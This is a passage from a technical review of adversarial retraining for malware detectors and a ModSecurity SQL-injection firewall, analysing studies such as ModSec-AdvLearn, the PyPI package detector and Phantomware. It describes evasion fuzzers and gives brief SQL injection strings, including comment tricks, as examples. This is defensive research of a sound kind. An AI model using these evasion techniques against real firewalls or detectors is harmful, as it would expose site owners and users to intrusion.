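Here εᵢ is the loss from the strongest attack on object i minus the loss from the attack that the search found. In the example, ε is 2.127 − 0.474 = 1.653, and the right-hand side is 2.157. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen also extend their analysis to approximate attacks, but a developer who relies on black-box search usually cannot measure εᵢ. For tree ensembles, the developer can measure it with the exact solver, if they can give the solver the right constraints.

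Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove a related result. If the best possible attack policy succeeds with probability 1 − p, the detector is robust with probability p. This is nearly true by definition, and the difficulty is finding that policy.

### Attacker and defender as a bilevel problem

Jurečková and colleagues describe retraining as a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation problem with another one inside it. The defender chooses the model w, knowing that the attacker will then choose the best manipulation against it:

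min over w of the average of L(y, f_w(φ(h(z, δ*(w)))))

where δ*(w) is the permitted manipulation that maximises the attacker's own objective. In ordinary adversarial training the attacker maximises the defender's loss, whereas here the two sides can have different goals. For example, an attacker may care only about whether the file gets through.

An exact solution would require choosing w by anticipating the attacker's response. Jurečková and colleagues instead used what is essentially the RAD loop, with a random forest as the model and MAB-Malware as the attack. They ran it separately for three families of Windows malware (Mokes, Strab and DCRat) and compared the result with ordinary training and with a single round of retraining. They then tested each finished detector by running MAB-Malware against it, using files that none of the detectors had trained on.

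| Malware family | Evasion rate, ordinary training | Evasion rate, one round | Evasion rate, full loop | New evasive samples in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% | 130, 139, 5, 4 |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% | 128, 118, 25, 99, 1 |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% | 155, 155, 155 |

One round of retraining was nearly enough for Mokes but had almost no effect on DCRat, for which the attack produced a full batch of 155 evasive samples three times in a row and then found none. A developer who had stopped after the second round would have concluded that retraining didn't work. Strab was also unpredictable, with the number of new samples falling to 25 and then rising to 99.

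The Mokes figures are hard to reconcile. After one round of retraining, very few test files evaded the detector, yet the next search found 139 new evasive versions of training files. Jurečková and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Each family had only 500 samples, half of them benign, divided between training, validation and testing. The evasion rates match test sets of about 48, 53 and 50 malicious files, so Strab's remaining 1.89% evasion rate represents a single file. The reported hundredfold rise in attacker queries per success, from 31 to 3,118, therefore seems to rest on that one file. With no evasions among 50 files, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 6%.

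Jurečková and colleagues chose these families because MAB-Malware had done well against them. For example, it got 1,010 of 1,026 DCRat files past a detector. This choice makes the improvement easy to see, but the results may not carry over to other families. Each detector also had to recognise only one family, whereas a detector in use would have to recognise many at once.

The researchers conclude that the loop reached an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain much by changing its strategy alone. But their only evidence is that MAB-Malware stopped finding new evasions, which doesn't rule out gains from a different attack.

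### Whether the loop settles

RAD must eventually stop if the attacker can produce only a finite number of altered objects, because every round except the last adds at least one new sample and the loop never discards any. This guarantee has little practical value, since a 20-character comment in a web request can take about 10³⁹ forms, far too many to add one at a time. Developers can ignore variants that give the same feature vector as an earlier sample, but the number of distinct vectors may still be enormous.

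In practice, retraining loops usually end because the search runs out of attempts. McFadden and colleagues tested the effect of the search budget in a 15-round loop that hardened Android malware detectors. With the same budget in every round, the number of new evasive samples fell from 15,776 in the first round to 88 in the eleventh. In a second run, they doubled the budget after every five rounds, and the eleventh round produced 3,444 new evasive samples, even though the detectors had already trained on more of them than in the first run. A developer who saw only the fixed-budget run could easily have concluded that the detectors were robust when the search was too weak.

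Loops that train only on the newest attacks may never settle at all. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved this for a simple linear classifier. Suppose one feature averages 0.01 for malicious inputs and −0.01 for benign ones, and an attacker can shift it by 0.02 in either class:

1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight, because higher values suggest malice.
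2. The attacker lowers it for malicious inputs and raises it for benign ones, so the averages become −0.01 and 0.01.
3. The developer refits on these altered inputs alone, and the weight becomes negative.
4. The attacker now shifts the feature the other way, and the averages become 0.03 and −0.03.
5. The developer refits again, and the weight turns positive.

The cycle then repeats. Balcan and colleagues show that the game has an equilibrium in which the classifier gives no weight to features the attacker can easily shift, but alternating between attack and retraining doesn't reach it when there are enough of these features. In an experiment with 2,000 features, the classifier trained this way got every unaltered input right and every attacked input wrong. A classifier trained directly against the worst-case change was 70% accurate on both, because it relied on one feature that was right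 70% of the time and that the attacker couldn't usefully change.

Keeping old samples should help. In the example, the original malicious inputs average 0.01 and the altered ones −0.01, so together they average zero and the classifier gains little by using the feature. When Balcan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, fitting it more closely to the newest attacks made it less robust. Accuracy under attack fell by about 10 percentage points when they took two training steps per round instead of one, and by almost 20 when they took three. Keeping old samples matters especially for tree ensembles, because an ensemble refitted from scratch on only the latest samples would retain nothing from earlier rounds. Balcan and colleagues didn't test trees, but the risk of cycling seems at least as great for them.

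A neural network updated in small steps remembers more, but it can still forget. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues saw temporary drops in accuracy when their network was learning to tell malware families apart, which they blamed partly on forgetting and reduced by changing the ratio of clean to altered reports. Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues (2021), in *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, point out that an attacker could exploit forgetting by using one kind of manipulation for a long time and then switching to another that the detector has forgotten. Storing every sample would prevent this, but a network monitor may see too much traffic to store, so they suggest keeping a small set of representative samples for retraining.

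Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tested retraining on a classifier of network traffic, using data from Locked Shields, an annual cyberdefence exercise. The attack changed the traffic's features over at most five steps, and after one round of retraining it largely stopped working. The researchers doubt that this result would last, because the attacker was looking for small changes. Real attackers can often change their traffic completely and easily, for example by encrypting it or switching to another protocol.

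In another experiment, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender at the same time. The attacker soon learned to fool the defender reliably, and then its success suddenly collapsed. But the defender didn't recover. It settled at an average reward of about 0.4, meaning it labelled only around four in ten samples correctly, and the researchers couldn't explain why. So a failing attacker isn't enough to show that the loop has produced a good detector.

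High accuracy on the evasive samples from the loop doesn't prove that the detector is robust. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues warn that these samples all come from the same attack policy, including any the developer holds back for testing. To look for remaining weak points, they train a new attacker from scratch against the finished detector and run it on files they haven't used before.

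## What retraining gains against fresh attacks: a web firewall

The 2025 version of *ModSec-AdvLearn* reports how well six web firewall models withstood fresh attacks on two datasets, before and after retraining. Fresh attacks are optimised anew against each finished model.

### The firewall and the test

The firewall, ModSecurity, has to catch SQL injections. For example, a login page may paste the visitor's username into a database command that also checks the password. An attacker who types `admin'-- ` closes the quotation early, and the two dashes turn the rest of the command, including the password check, into a comment. The attacker then logs in as the administrator without a password.

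The researchers replaced the experts' weights with six trained models, whose features are the firewall's 62 yes-or-no rules against SQL injection. The rules come in four nested sets called paranoia levels, from level 1, the smallest and the default, to level 4, which contains all 62. Four of the models were ordinary linear models: two support vector machines (SVMs), which look for a boundary that leaves a wide margin between the classes, and two logistic regressions. One model of each kind had an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to zero, and the other had an L2 penalty, which mainly keeps weights small. The remaining two models were a random forest and SecSVM, a linear model designed to resist evasion.

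The web-traffic dataset is more realistic than the synthetic one. In the synthetic dataset, software generated the benign database queries from a restricted grammar, and security-testing tools such as sqlmap generated the attacks. The web-traffic dataset contains legitimate requests collected from real websites and attacks from several sources, including sqlmap running scripts that disguise its requests.

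To harden a model, the researchers took 5,000 malicious training requests and ran the mutation fuzzer WAF-A-MoLE on each, using up to 2,000 queries per request. That could take 10 million queries per model, so they called the firewall's rules directly from Python instead of running a web server. They then retrained the model once. Their pseudocode adds the evasive samples to the training data, but the sample counts show that these samples replaced their originals. Evasive samples made up half of the malicious training requests in the synthetic dataset and a quarter in the web-traffic dataset.

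For the test, they ran the fuzzer again, separately against each model, including the retrained ones, using malicious requests that no model had trained on. They set the fuzzer to lower each model's score as far as it could.

Attacking real requests can expose weaknesses that numerical attacks miss. *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* (2026) describes a detector, based on a small language model, that was 99.77% accurate under the fast gradient sign method. Attackers could still evade it by putting inline comments in their queries.

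### Detection before and after retraining

The table gives detection rates at 1% false positives with all 62 rules. The linear models shown are the ones with an L1 penalty.

| Dataset | Model | Unaltered attacks, before retraining | Unaltered attacks, after | Fresh attacks, before retraining | Fresh attacks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | SVM | 86.80% | 85.30% | 63.97% | 82.55% |
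| Synthetic | Logistic regression | 86.60% | 84.10% | 60.62% | 79.85% |
| Synthetic | Random forest | 87.00% | 87.22% | 64.30% | 84.90% |
| Web traffic | SVM | 99.41% | 99.26% | 69.86% | 93.46% |
| Web traffic | Logistic regression | 99.46% | 99.61% | 88.89% | 94.03% |
| Web traffic | Random forest | 99.56% | 99.65% | 87.45% | 95.07% |

Retraining raised the random forest's detection rate under attack by 20.6 percentage points on the synthetic data and 7.6 points on the web traffic. In both cases, it cut the share of attacks that the forest missed by about three-fifths, from 35.70% to 15.10% on the synthetic data and from 12.55% to 4.93% on the web traffic.

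On the synthetic data, the retrained forest misses 12.78% of undisguised attacks. Altering the attacks with the fuzzer raised the miss rate by only 2.3 percentage points, compared with 22.7 before retraining. Most of the remaining misses are therefore ordinary detection failures, which training on additional evasive samples may not fix.

Retraining did little harm to performance on clean data. The forest's detection rate on unaltered attacks rose slightly on both datasets, while the four ordinary linear models lost 1.5 to 2.5 points on the synthetic data.

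*ModSec-AdvLearn* reports an improvement in robustness of up to 85%. This is a relative gain over ModSecurity with its default weights, which caught at best 45.86% of fresh attacks on the synthetic data, using the rules of level 2. The retrained forest caught 84.90%, which is 1.85 times as high, or 39 percentage points more. Nearly half of that difference came without evasive samples, because a forest with ordinary training already caught 64.30%. On the web traffic, ordinary training accounts for 28 of the 35.6 points between the best default setting and the retrained forest.

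On the web traffic, switching on more rules without retraining the weights cut the default firewall's detection rate under attack from 59.50% at level 1 to 30.85% at level 4. The extra rules also fire on benign requests, so the threshold has to rise to keep false positives at 1%.

Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) found smaller gains in *Adversarial ModSecurity*, an earlier version of the study that used an older set of 49 rules and only the synthetic data. Retraining raised their forest's detection rate under attack from 63.00% to 78.95%, but lowered its rate on unaltered attacks from 87.55% to 84.45%. They added the evasive samples to the training set without removing the originals. The rules and the training mix both changed between the versions, so the comparison can't show which change made the difference.

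### A robust linear model without a search

For a linear model, a developer can work out the worst change to the features with algebra and skip the search. Suppose an attacker can alter the feature vector x directly, by a total amount of at most λ. With yes-or-no rules, λ = 2 means switching any two rules on or off. The goal is

min over w of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖₁ ≤ λ of L(yᵢ, f_w(xᵢ + δᵢ)),

where ‖δ‖₁ is the L1 size of the change. The label y is +1 for malicious and −1 for benign, and the model f_w(x) = w·x + b gives a positive value for malicious requests. An SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f_w(x)), which is zero once a request is on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. After the attacker's change, the quantity inside the hinge loss is

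1 − y·f_w(x + δ) = 1 − y·f_w(x) − y·(w·δ).

Only the last term depends on δ, and it has a simple limit:

−y·(w·δ) ≤ Σⱼ |wⱼ|·|δⱼ| ≤ λ‖w‖∞

Here ‖w‖∞ is the largest weight, ignoring its sign. If features can take any value, the attacker reaches this limit by spending the whole budget on the feature with that weight. The inner maximisation therefore disappears, and the training problem becomes

min over w of Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f_w(xᵢ)) + λ‖w‖∞.

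The developer can get the same effect by requiring every weight to lie between −t and t and choosing t instead of λ. Training then becomes a linear program, which standard solvers handle without evasive samples. This method, called SecSVM, comes from *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware, which explains that the method limits how far the score can fall for each feature changed. That limit is lowest when all the weights are equally large, because the attacker then has no especially valuable feature to remove.

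The last step of the derivation loses the exact equivalence between the penalty and the worst case. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the two match exactly when no linear model separates the training data perfectly and the attacker has one budget to share among *all* the training samples. In the firewall version, each request has its own budget, so the loss of every request can rise by up to λ‖w‖∞, and a strict bound would add the penalty once per request. The difference matters little for choosing the strength of the penalty, because developers tune it anyway.

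The four-rule firewall, with weights of 3, 2, 2 and 0 and a threshold of 4, shows how pessimistic the formula can be. The original malicious request scores 7, so f is 3 and the hinge loss is 0. An attacker who can flip two rules does best by switching off rule 1 and either rule 2 or rule 3, which brings f to −2 and the loss to 3. The algebra instead allows the attacker to switch off rule 1 twice, which is impossible, and this gives an f of −3 and a loss of 4. The final formula adds the penalty to the original loss, which gives 0 + 2 × 3 = 6, twice the true worst case.

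### Where SecSVM succeeds and fails

SecSVM did very well on the web traffic and poorly on the synthetic data. The table compares its detection rates under fresh attack with those of the ordinary SVM with an L1 penalty, both at 1% false positives.

| Rules and training | Synthetic, ordinary SVM | Synthetic, SecSVM | Web traffic, ordinary SVM | Web traffic, SecSVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 37.10% | 57.65% | 69.90% | 86.50% |
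| Level 2 | 59.90% | 76.71% | 70.87% | 97.76% |
| Level 3 | 62.72% | 61.96% | 67.02% | 98.26% |
| Level 4 | 63.97% | 58.68% | 69.86% | 98.26% |
| Level 4, retrained | 82.55% | 81.84% | 93.46% | 98.41% |

On the web traffic, SecSVM with all 62 rules caught 98.26% of fresh attacks without a search for evasive samples, more than the retrained random forest. Retraining it on evasive samples added almost nothing. On the synthetic data, SecSVM with the same rules caught only 58.68%, fewer than the ordinary SVM. Retraining on evasive samples raised its rate to 81.84%.

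The failure on the synthetic data appears only with the rules that levels 3 and 4 add. At level 2, SecSVM caught 76.71% without training on any evasive samples, about ten points more than the next best model at that level. The researchers suggest that the fuzzer exploits the additional rules by removing patterns that were important during training. SecSVM may be especially exposed because its cap spreads the weight across 61 of the 62 rules, whereas the SVM with an L1 penalty uses 37. The researchers retrained only level 4 models, so a retrained level 2 model might do better still.

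Capping the weights works best when an attacker can change features one at a time. Spam is an example, because a sender can add or remove a single word without affecting the others. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) tested a penalty on a spam filter's largest weight in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. The SVM with this penalty was the most secure of the five they compared.

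Firewall rules don't switch on and off independently, and SecSVM has no information about which ones an attacker can affect. In the four-rule firewall, manipulation A switches off rule 1, manipulation B switches off rule 2 but triggers rule 4, and neither affects rule 3. Evening out the first three weights to 7/3 each would keep the original score at 7, but a request with both manipulations would score only 2.33 and still get through. Retraining on that request instead raised the weight of rule 4 to 3, and the request then scored 5.

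The original Android version of SecSVM could partly deal with this because it allowed different caps for different features, depending on how easily an attacker could change each feature. The firewall version has a single cap for all rules. To set separate caps, the developer would need to know which rules the manipulations can switch off, which requires running the manipulations on real requests.

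The researchers also chose the cap by cross-validation on unaltered training requests, which did not measure robustness. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* recommends choosing such settings by a combination of ordinary accuracy and performance under simulated attack. A different cap might have improved the synthetic result.

*ModSec-AdvLearn* doesn't explain why the web traffic was so much easier for SecSVM. One likely reason is that malicious and benign requests are easier to tell apart in that traffic. SecSVM caught 99.50% of the unaltered attacks there, and many may have scored so far above the threshold that evading detection required a large drop in score. On the synthetic data it caught only 82.58%, and many of the attacks it did catch were probably already close to the threshold.

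### Where the weight moved

To find out why retraining worked, the researchers measured how the fuzzer affected each rule. Let aᵢ be the share of original attacks that trigger rule i, and aᵢ′ the share of their evasive versions that do. The difference is

Δaᵢ = aᵢ − aᵢ′.

A positive value means the fuzzer tends to switch the rule off, zero means it has no overall effect, and a negative value means its edits trigger the rule by accident.

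In a linear model, these differences determine how far an attack lowers the average score:

average drop in score = Σᵢ wᵢ·Δaᵢ

For the request with manipulations A and B, the differences are 1, 1, 0 and −1. With the old weights of 3, 2, 2 and 0, the drop is 3 + 2 = 5, which takes the score from 7 to 2. With the retrained weights of 3, 2, 2 and 3, the drop is 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, which takes the score from 7 to 5. The attack switches off the same rules as before, but the rule it sets off now adds 3 to the score.

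The same thing happened in the full firewall. The fuzzer tended to switch off more than a third of the 62 rules, and the ordinary SVM had put most of its positive weight on those. Retraining spread the weight over more rules and favoured the ones that the fuzzer either couldn't switch off or triggered by accident. The number of rules the SVM used rose from 37 to 42 on the synthetic data and from 35 to 41 on the web traffic. Demontis and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a model that relies on few features needs less computation and is easier to interpret, but an attacker can evade it by changing fewer features.

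An edit meant to hide an attack from one firewall rule can trigger another. Rule 942440, as Montaruli and colleagues print it, matches the marks that open and close a database comment, `/*` and `*/`. An attacker can replace the first space in `admin' OR 1=1` with an empty comment to get `admin'/**/OR 1=1`, which the database treats the same way. The change may stop another rule from matching, but it also triggers rule 942440, unless something else in the request had already triggered it.

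This analysis mainly explains why the retrained SVM resists the old attacks, because the researchers measured the differences with attacks optimised against the *unhardened* SVM. A fresh attack may switch off other rules. It usually fails, as the retrained SVM's detection rate of 82.55% shows, but the analysis doesn't identify which rules stop it. The retrained SVM also gives negative weights to some of the rules that the fuzzer can switch off. An attacker could exploit this, because a request that triggers such a rule looks *more* benign.

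The analysis covers only the linear model. The researchers think the random forest is more robust because it responds to combinations of rules, so an attacker has to change several of them consistently. That is plausible, and the forest beat the ordinary linear models on both datasets after retraining, but the researchers didn't examine its trees to check.

### The same fuzzer on both sides

WAF-A-MoLE produced both the training attacks and the test attacks. The researchers optimised the test attacks anew against each retrained model, so the model's high detection rates can't come from memorising 5,000 requests. But every attack uses the same seven kinds of edit. Giving weight to rules that these edits trigger by accident protects the firewall only against attackers whose edits also trigger them, and a new kind of edit might not.

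Montaruli and colleagues defend using a single fuzzer, WAF-A-MoLE, by arguing that others optimise their attacks less well and often use only some of the same edits, so testing with them could make the firewall look more robust than it is. That is a good reason to keep WAF-A-MoLE, but the test could also include other attacks and report the worst result. Karakoc and Yilmaz (2026), in *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, compared seven attack generators on ten firewalls and found that none was best against all ten.

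The fuzzer may also miss evasive requests that its own edits could produce. The researchers chose 2,000 queries because the search had converged by then, but it may have got stuck before finding an evasive request. Retraining could make getting stuck more likely. In the four-rule firewall, manipulation B lowered the score from 7 to 5 before retraining, but afterwards it raises the score to 8. WAF-A-MoLE would therefore discard B and never explore a combination that starts with it. This doesn't matter in the toy firewall, because no combination evades it after retraining. With 62 rules and far more possible edits, some evasive requests may be reachable only through a first edit that now raises the score, so part of the measured gain may come from the search getting harder. A genetic algorithm using the same seven edits could test this.

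## How many evasive samples to add, and the cost to ordinary detection

Retraining the web firewalls barely changed how well they caught unaltered attacks, even when evasive requests made up half of their malicious training data. But Montaruli and colleagues got worse results with their detector of malicious Python packages. They retrained it with different numbers of evasive packages and tested it on months of real PyPI uploads, and most of the retrained versions caught less malware than the original.

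### Results on the benchmark

They trained the detector on MalwareBench, a 2023 collection of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 benign packages. They divided it into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and averaged the results over the five splits. For each split, their black-box search made altered versions of the malicious training packages. They added 20% of these altered packages to the originals, retrained the detector, and ran the search again on the test packages against the retrained detector.

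The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate. The older feature set lacks the counts of security-sensitive function calls, suspicious behaviours and obfuscation patterns that Montaruli and colleagues added.

| XGBoost detector | Unaltered packages | Fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full features, ordinary training | 95.27% | 24.30% |
| Full features, retrained | 95.64% | 86.81% |
| Older features, ordinary training | 93.00% | 14.00% |
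| Older features, retrained | 93.20% | 85.87% |

With the full features, the detection rate under attack rose from 24.30% to 86.81%, or 3.6 times the starting rate. The paper describes this improvement as 2.5×, which appears to be the increase divided by the starting rate: (86.81 − 24.30) / 24.30 = 2.57. The share of altered packages that evaded detection fell from 75.70% to 13.19%.

Retraining worked almost as well with the older features as with the full detector's features, some of which count patterns that the search produces, such as calls that decode Base64 text. Most of the gain in robustness on this benchmark therefore came from the added samples. As with the firewall, the training and test attacks use the same manipulations.

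The rise on unaltered packages, from 95.27% to 95.64%, is too small to count as a benefit. Each test split has about 638 malicious packages, so the difference is two or three packages per split. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also saw clean accuracy rise slightly after hardening their antivirus network. They note that the hardened network had trained for 15 more rounds than the original, and that adversarial training can act as regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. An ordinary network trained for the same number of rounds would show how much of the rise came from the extra training.

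### Trying different shares on live releases

To decide how many evasive packages to add, Montaruli and colleagues tested ten different proportions on 122,398 releases that appeared on PyPI over 80 days in late 2024. They labelled the releases using two databases of malicious packages and manually checked every release their detectors flagged. This identified 354 malicious releases. Any malware these steps missed was counted as benign.

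| Share of evasive packages added | Malicious releases caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 242 | 68.4% |
| 10% | 223 | 63.0% |
| 20% | 246 | 69.5% |
| 30% | 226 | 63.8% |
| 40% | 231 | 65.3% |
| 50% | 237 | 66.9% |
| 60% | 226 | 63.8% |
| 70% | 239 | 67.5% |
| 80% | 227 | 64.1% |
| 90% | 220 | 62.1% |
| 100% | 146 | 41.2% |

Every version raised between 1,210 and 1,220 false alarms, so we can compare them fairly by the number of malicious releases they caught. Only the 20% version caught more than the unhardened detector, and only four more. The other versions, from 10% to 90%, caught an average of 229, 13 fewer than the unhardened detector.

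Montaruli and colleagues chose 20% because it did best on these releases, then used the same releases to compare the hardened detector with the original. Picking the best of ten settings favours one that did well by chance. The results also rise and fall between 10% and 90% with no clear trend, as random variation between fits would produce. The four extra detections are therefore very weak evidence that evasive samples help with real malware. The more reliable finding is that a detector can become much more robust on the benchmark and still catch slightly less of what attackers are uploading.

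The net gain of four also includes some losses. Together, the original and 20% versions caught 254 malicious releases. Of the 66 that showed some form of the obfuscation that the search uses, the original caught 59 and the 20% version caught 65. Of the other 188, the original caught 183 and the 20% version caught 181. These counts imply that the 20% version caught 12 releases that the original missed, but missed eight that the original caught.

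Security teams call the second kind of change a regression, and it also happens without adversarial training. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues found that updating a detector with new data causes regressions on up to 3–6% of malware. The eight lost releases are 3.3% of those the original PyPI detector caught, so hardening at the 20% share seems no more disruptive than a routine update.

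Better features helped much more than evasive samples. With the older features, the ordinary detector caught only 156 of the 354 malicious releases, and retraining raised that to 183. Switching to the full features without any evasive samples raised it to 242. Retraining may have helped more with the older features because the model had more left to learn about obfuscation. The two feature sets differed by only about two points on the benchmark's unaltered packages, so the larger gap on these releases would have been hard to predict from the benchmark.

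### Why too many evasive samples hurt

A model learns what malware looks like from the mix of examples in its training data, and adding evasive samples changes that mix. If real attackers rarely alter their packages in the same way, the model may get worse at catching ordinary malware while getting better at catching a kind that rarely occurs.

Suppose a detector may flag at most 1% of benign packages. Of 100 malicious training packages, 60 call a system command openly, 25 hide their commands in encoded strings, and 15 do neither. Each of the two signs also appears in 1% of benign packages, and no package has both, so the detector can act on only one of them. It flags open calls and catches 60% of the malware.

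The developer then adds an evasive version of every malicious package, each with its commands encoded. Encoded strings now appear in 125 of the 200 malicious examples, and open calls in only 60. The retrained detector flags packages with encoded strings instead of those with open calls. It catches every evasive version, but its detection rate on unaltered malware drops from 60% to 25%. If the developer had added only 20 evasive packages, open calls would still have been more common than encoded strings, with 60 examples against 45, and the detector wouldn't have changed.

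A real model can combine nearly 400 features, so it can usually learn a new sign of malware from a modest number of evasive samples without losing an old one. But the limit on false positives still creates a tradeoff between them. If training raises the scores of packages with encoded strings, some benign packages will score higher too. The threshold then has to rise to keep false positives at 1%, and malware that scored just above the old threshold is missed.

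On PyPI, unaltered malware was the more common kind. Only 26% of the malicious releases that either detector caught showed any of these obfuscation patterns, and 12% used more than one technique. The search, in contrast, combines several techniques and tunes them against the detector. In a later sample of 92 malicious releases, 40 were obfuscated, but all 40 used Base64 or a similar encoding and only one disguised a function call. (The true share of obfuscated malware may be higher, because these figures leave out packages that the detectors missed.)

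The way Montaruli and colleagues picked the evasive packages complicates this explanation. They took the packages with the highest model scores first, so the 20% version trained on the altered packages that looked most malicious, which are the least evasive. The ordinary detector still caught 24.30% of altered test packages, so if the training packages behaved similarly, nearly all of the chosen fifth had failed to evade it. Training on them still raised detection under fresh attack to 86.81%, which suggests that a developer who discards failed attempts may be losing useful samples.

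Increasing the share also meant adding increasingly evasive packages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more samples from that of harder ones. The pattern suggests that the hardest samples caused much of the drop in detection. Going from 10% to 90% led to only three fewer catches, while going from 90% to 100% led to 74 fewer. The last tenth consists of the packages the model scored as most benign, and training it to label them malicious probably raises the scores of many harmless packages as well. The study doesn't compare a random fifth with the highest- and lowest-scoring fifths, a comparison that would test this explanation. It also doesn't report robustness at shares other than 20%, so it is unclear how much robustness a developer loses by adding fewer samples.

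*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) varied the share of Android malware attacked in each pass through the training data, from 10% to 100%. Too few evasive samples gave weak robustness. As the share rose, neural networks often became more robust and lost little clean performance, while a linear SVM became more robust but lost much more clean performance. Bostani and colleagues recommend starting with a small share and raising it while monitoring both robustness and clean performance. In this test they altered feature vectors instead of real apps, and their only tree model was a single decision tree, so the results don't show what share suits a boosted ensemble trained on evasive samples found by search.

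Earlier attempts at hardening sometimes had far worse side effects. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) cites false positive rates that rose to as much as 85% for a PDF detector and to 67% for an Android detector after adversarial training. Adding too many samples may also undo the benefit. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) reports that adding more than 100 adversarial examples left a malware detector more vulnerable than before. The PyPI results are much better, but they still depend on limiting the number of added samples.

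### A fairer test on later releases

Montaruli and colleagues also compared the detectors on their 37-day sample of PyPI releases from spring 2025, which included 216 malicious ones. They had already settled on 20%, so this comparison doesn't have the same selection problem. They trained each detector both on MalwareBench alone and with the late-2024 releases added. To keep undetected malware out of the benign training data, they used only releases from packages that scored at least 8 on a popularity ranking. The results are again at a 1% false positive rate.

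| Training data | Caught, ordinary training | Caught, with evasive samples |
|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 147 (68.1%) | 153 (70.8%) |
| MalwareBench and late-2024 releases | 167 (77.3%) | 180 (83.3%) |

Evasive samples helped in both cases, and none of the four detectors raised noticeably more false alarms than the others. But six extra catches out of 216 could be chance. Judging that requires knowing how many releases each detector caught that the other missed, which Montaruli and colleagues report only for the earlier period. The gain of 13 is more convincing. The larger, more realistic training set may have kept the evasive samples from dominating what the model learned about malware, although the study doesn't test this.

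Recent real data improved ordinary detection more than evasive samples did. The ordinary detector caught 20 more packages when the late-2024 releases were added to its training data, six more when only evasive packages were added, and 33 more with both. A team that has to choose would do better to collect and label new releases first, but it would still need evasive samples to protect the detector if attackers start tuning their packages against it.

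The comparison covers only one operating point. PyPI's maintainers would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, where a small change in how the model scores unusual benign packages could matter more. Montaruli and colleagues report results at that rate for the final detector but not for an unhardened version, so the effect of hardening there is unknown.

### Do evasive samples help with new malware campaigns?

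When a new malware family appears, defenders may have only a handful of files to learn from. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) tested whether altering those files to make more training samples works, using MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes.

The experiment used 57 families of Windows malware, each with at least 100 files. For each family in turn, Rullo trained MalConv on only five of its files, along with about 44,500 malware files from the other families and a large set of benign programs. He then tested it on the family's ten newest files. The five training files had appeared just before those ten, which imitates the position of a defender who has seen the start of a campaign and has to detect the files that follow.

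On its own, MalConv caught all ten test files in 34 families. It missed at least one in each of the other 23, for a total of 60 misses among the 570 test files. Rullo then attacked the five training files of each family with 11 methods. Six used gradients, and five were versions of the genetic search GAMMA. The attacks continued after their first success to collect several evasive versions of each file.

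The 11 methods together produced 4,336 evasive samples, about 15 for each real file, but one version of GAMMA produced 2,443 of them and another only seven. The number of samples per family ranged from two to 155. Rullo counted only samples that MalConv labelled benign.

Rullo next fine-tuned MalConv on these samples together with about 2,000 ordinary files, changing only the network's last layer. More samples didn't reliably mean better detection. For the family Vflooder, of which MalConv originally caught one test file in ten, the results were:

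| Source of evasive samples | Number added | Test files caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the file header | 5 | 10 |
| Changing unused bytes between sections | 6 | 10 |
| GAMMA, adding content at the end | 36 | 10 |
| GAMMA, adding content between sections | 49 | 4 |
| Three less useful attacks combined | 55 | 4 |

Five samples from one attack had a larger effect than 49 from another, and the effect also varied by family. The version of GAMMA that inserts content between sections did poorly on Vflooder, but just five of its samples raised detection of the Mira family from nine files to ten.

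Rullo concludes that the variety of evasive samples matters more than their number. This is consistent with the results and with the risk that a search will find one trick and repeat it. But the evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots in which the useful samples lie farther from the original files. Rullo didn't measure variety beforehand to predict which samples would help. The test sets are also tiny, and ten files from one family may be so alike that a small shift in the model's decision boundary changes the classification of several at once.

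#### Skipping the search

Rullo's alternative, Phantomware, makes training samples without altering any malware. MalConv turns each file into 128 numbers before its last layer makes a decision. Phantomware works directly with those numbers, using the formula

m̃ = g + α · Δ.

Here g is the list of numbers for a benign file, chosen because it lies either close to the new family or at the edge of the benign files. Δ points from the chosen benign files towards the new family, with more weight on the numbers that best separate the two. α is a random fraction between 0.1 and 1. The synthetic sample m̃ goes into the training data with the label "malicious", and it need not correspond to a real program. If one of the 128 numbers is 2.0 for the benign file, Δ for that number is 1.5 and α is 0.4, the synthetic sample gets 2.6.

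Adding 50 such samples per family raised the number of test files caught from 510 to 558 out of 570. Adding 500 gave about the same result. The evasive samples from all 11 attacks combined did about as well as Phantomware in 18 of the 23 difficult families and worse in the other five. Phantomware took about six minutes per family, compared with almost 11 hours for running all the attacks, not including the time to check whether the altered programs still worked.

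Along with these gains, both methods increased false alarms. The original MalConv flagged fewer than 1% of benign files. After fine-tuning with Phantomware's samples, it flagged between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. After fine-tuning with the evasive samples, it flagged more than 10% for three families. A detector that checked PyPI's 2,500 daily releases at an 8% false positive rate would raise about 200 false alarms a day.

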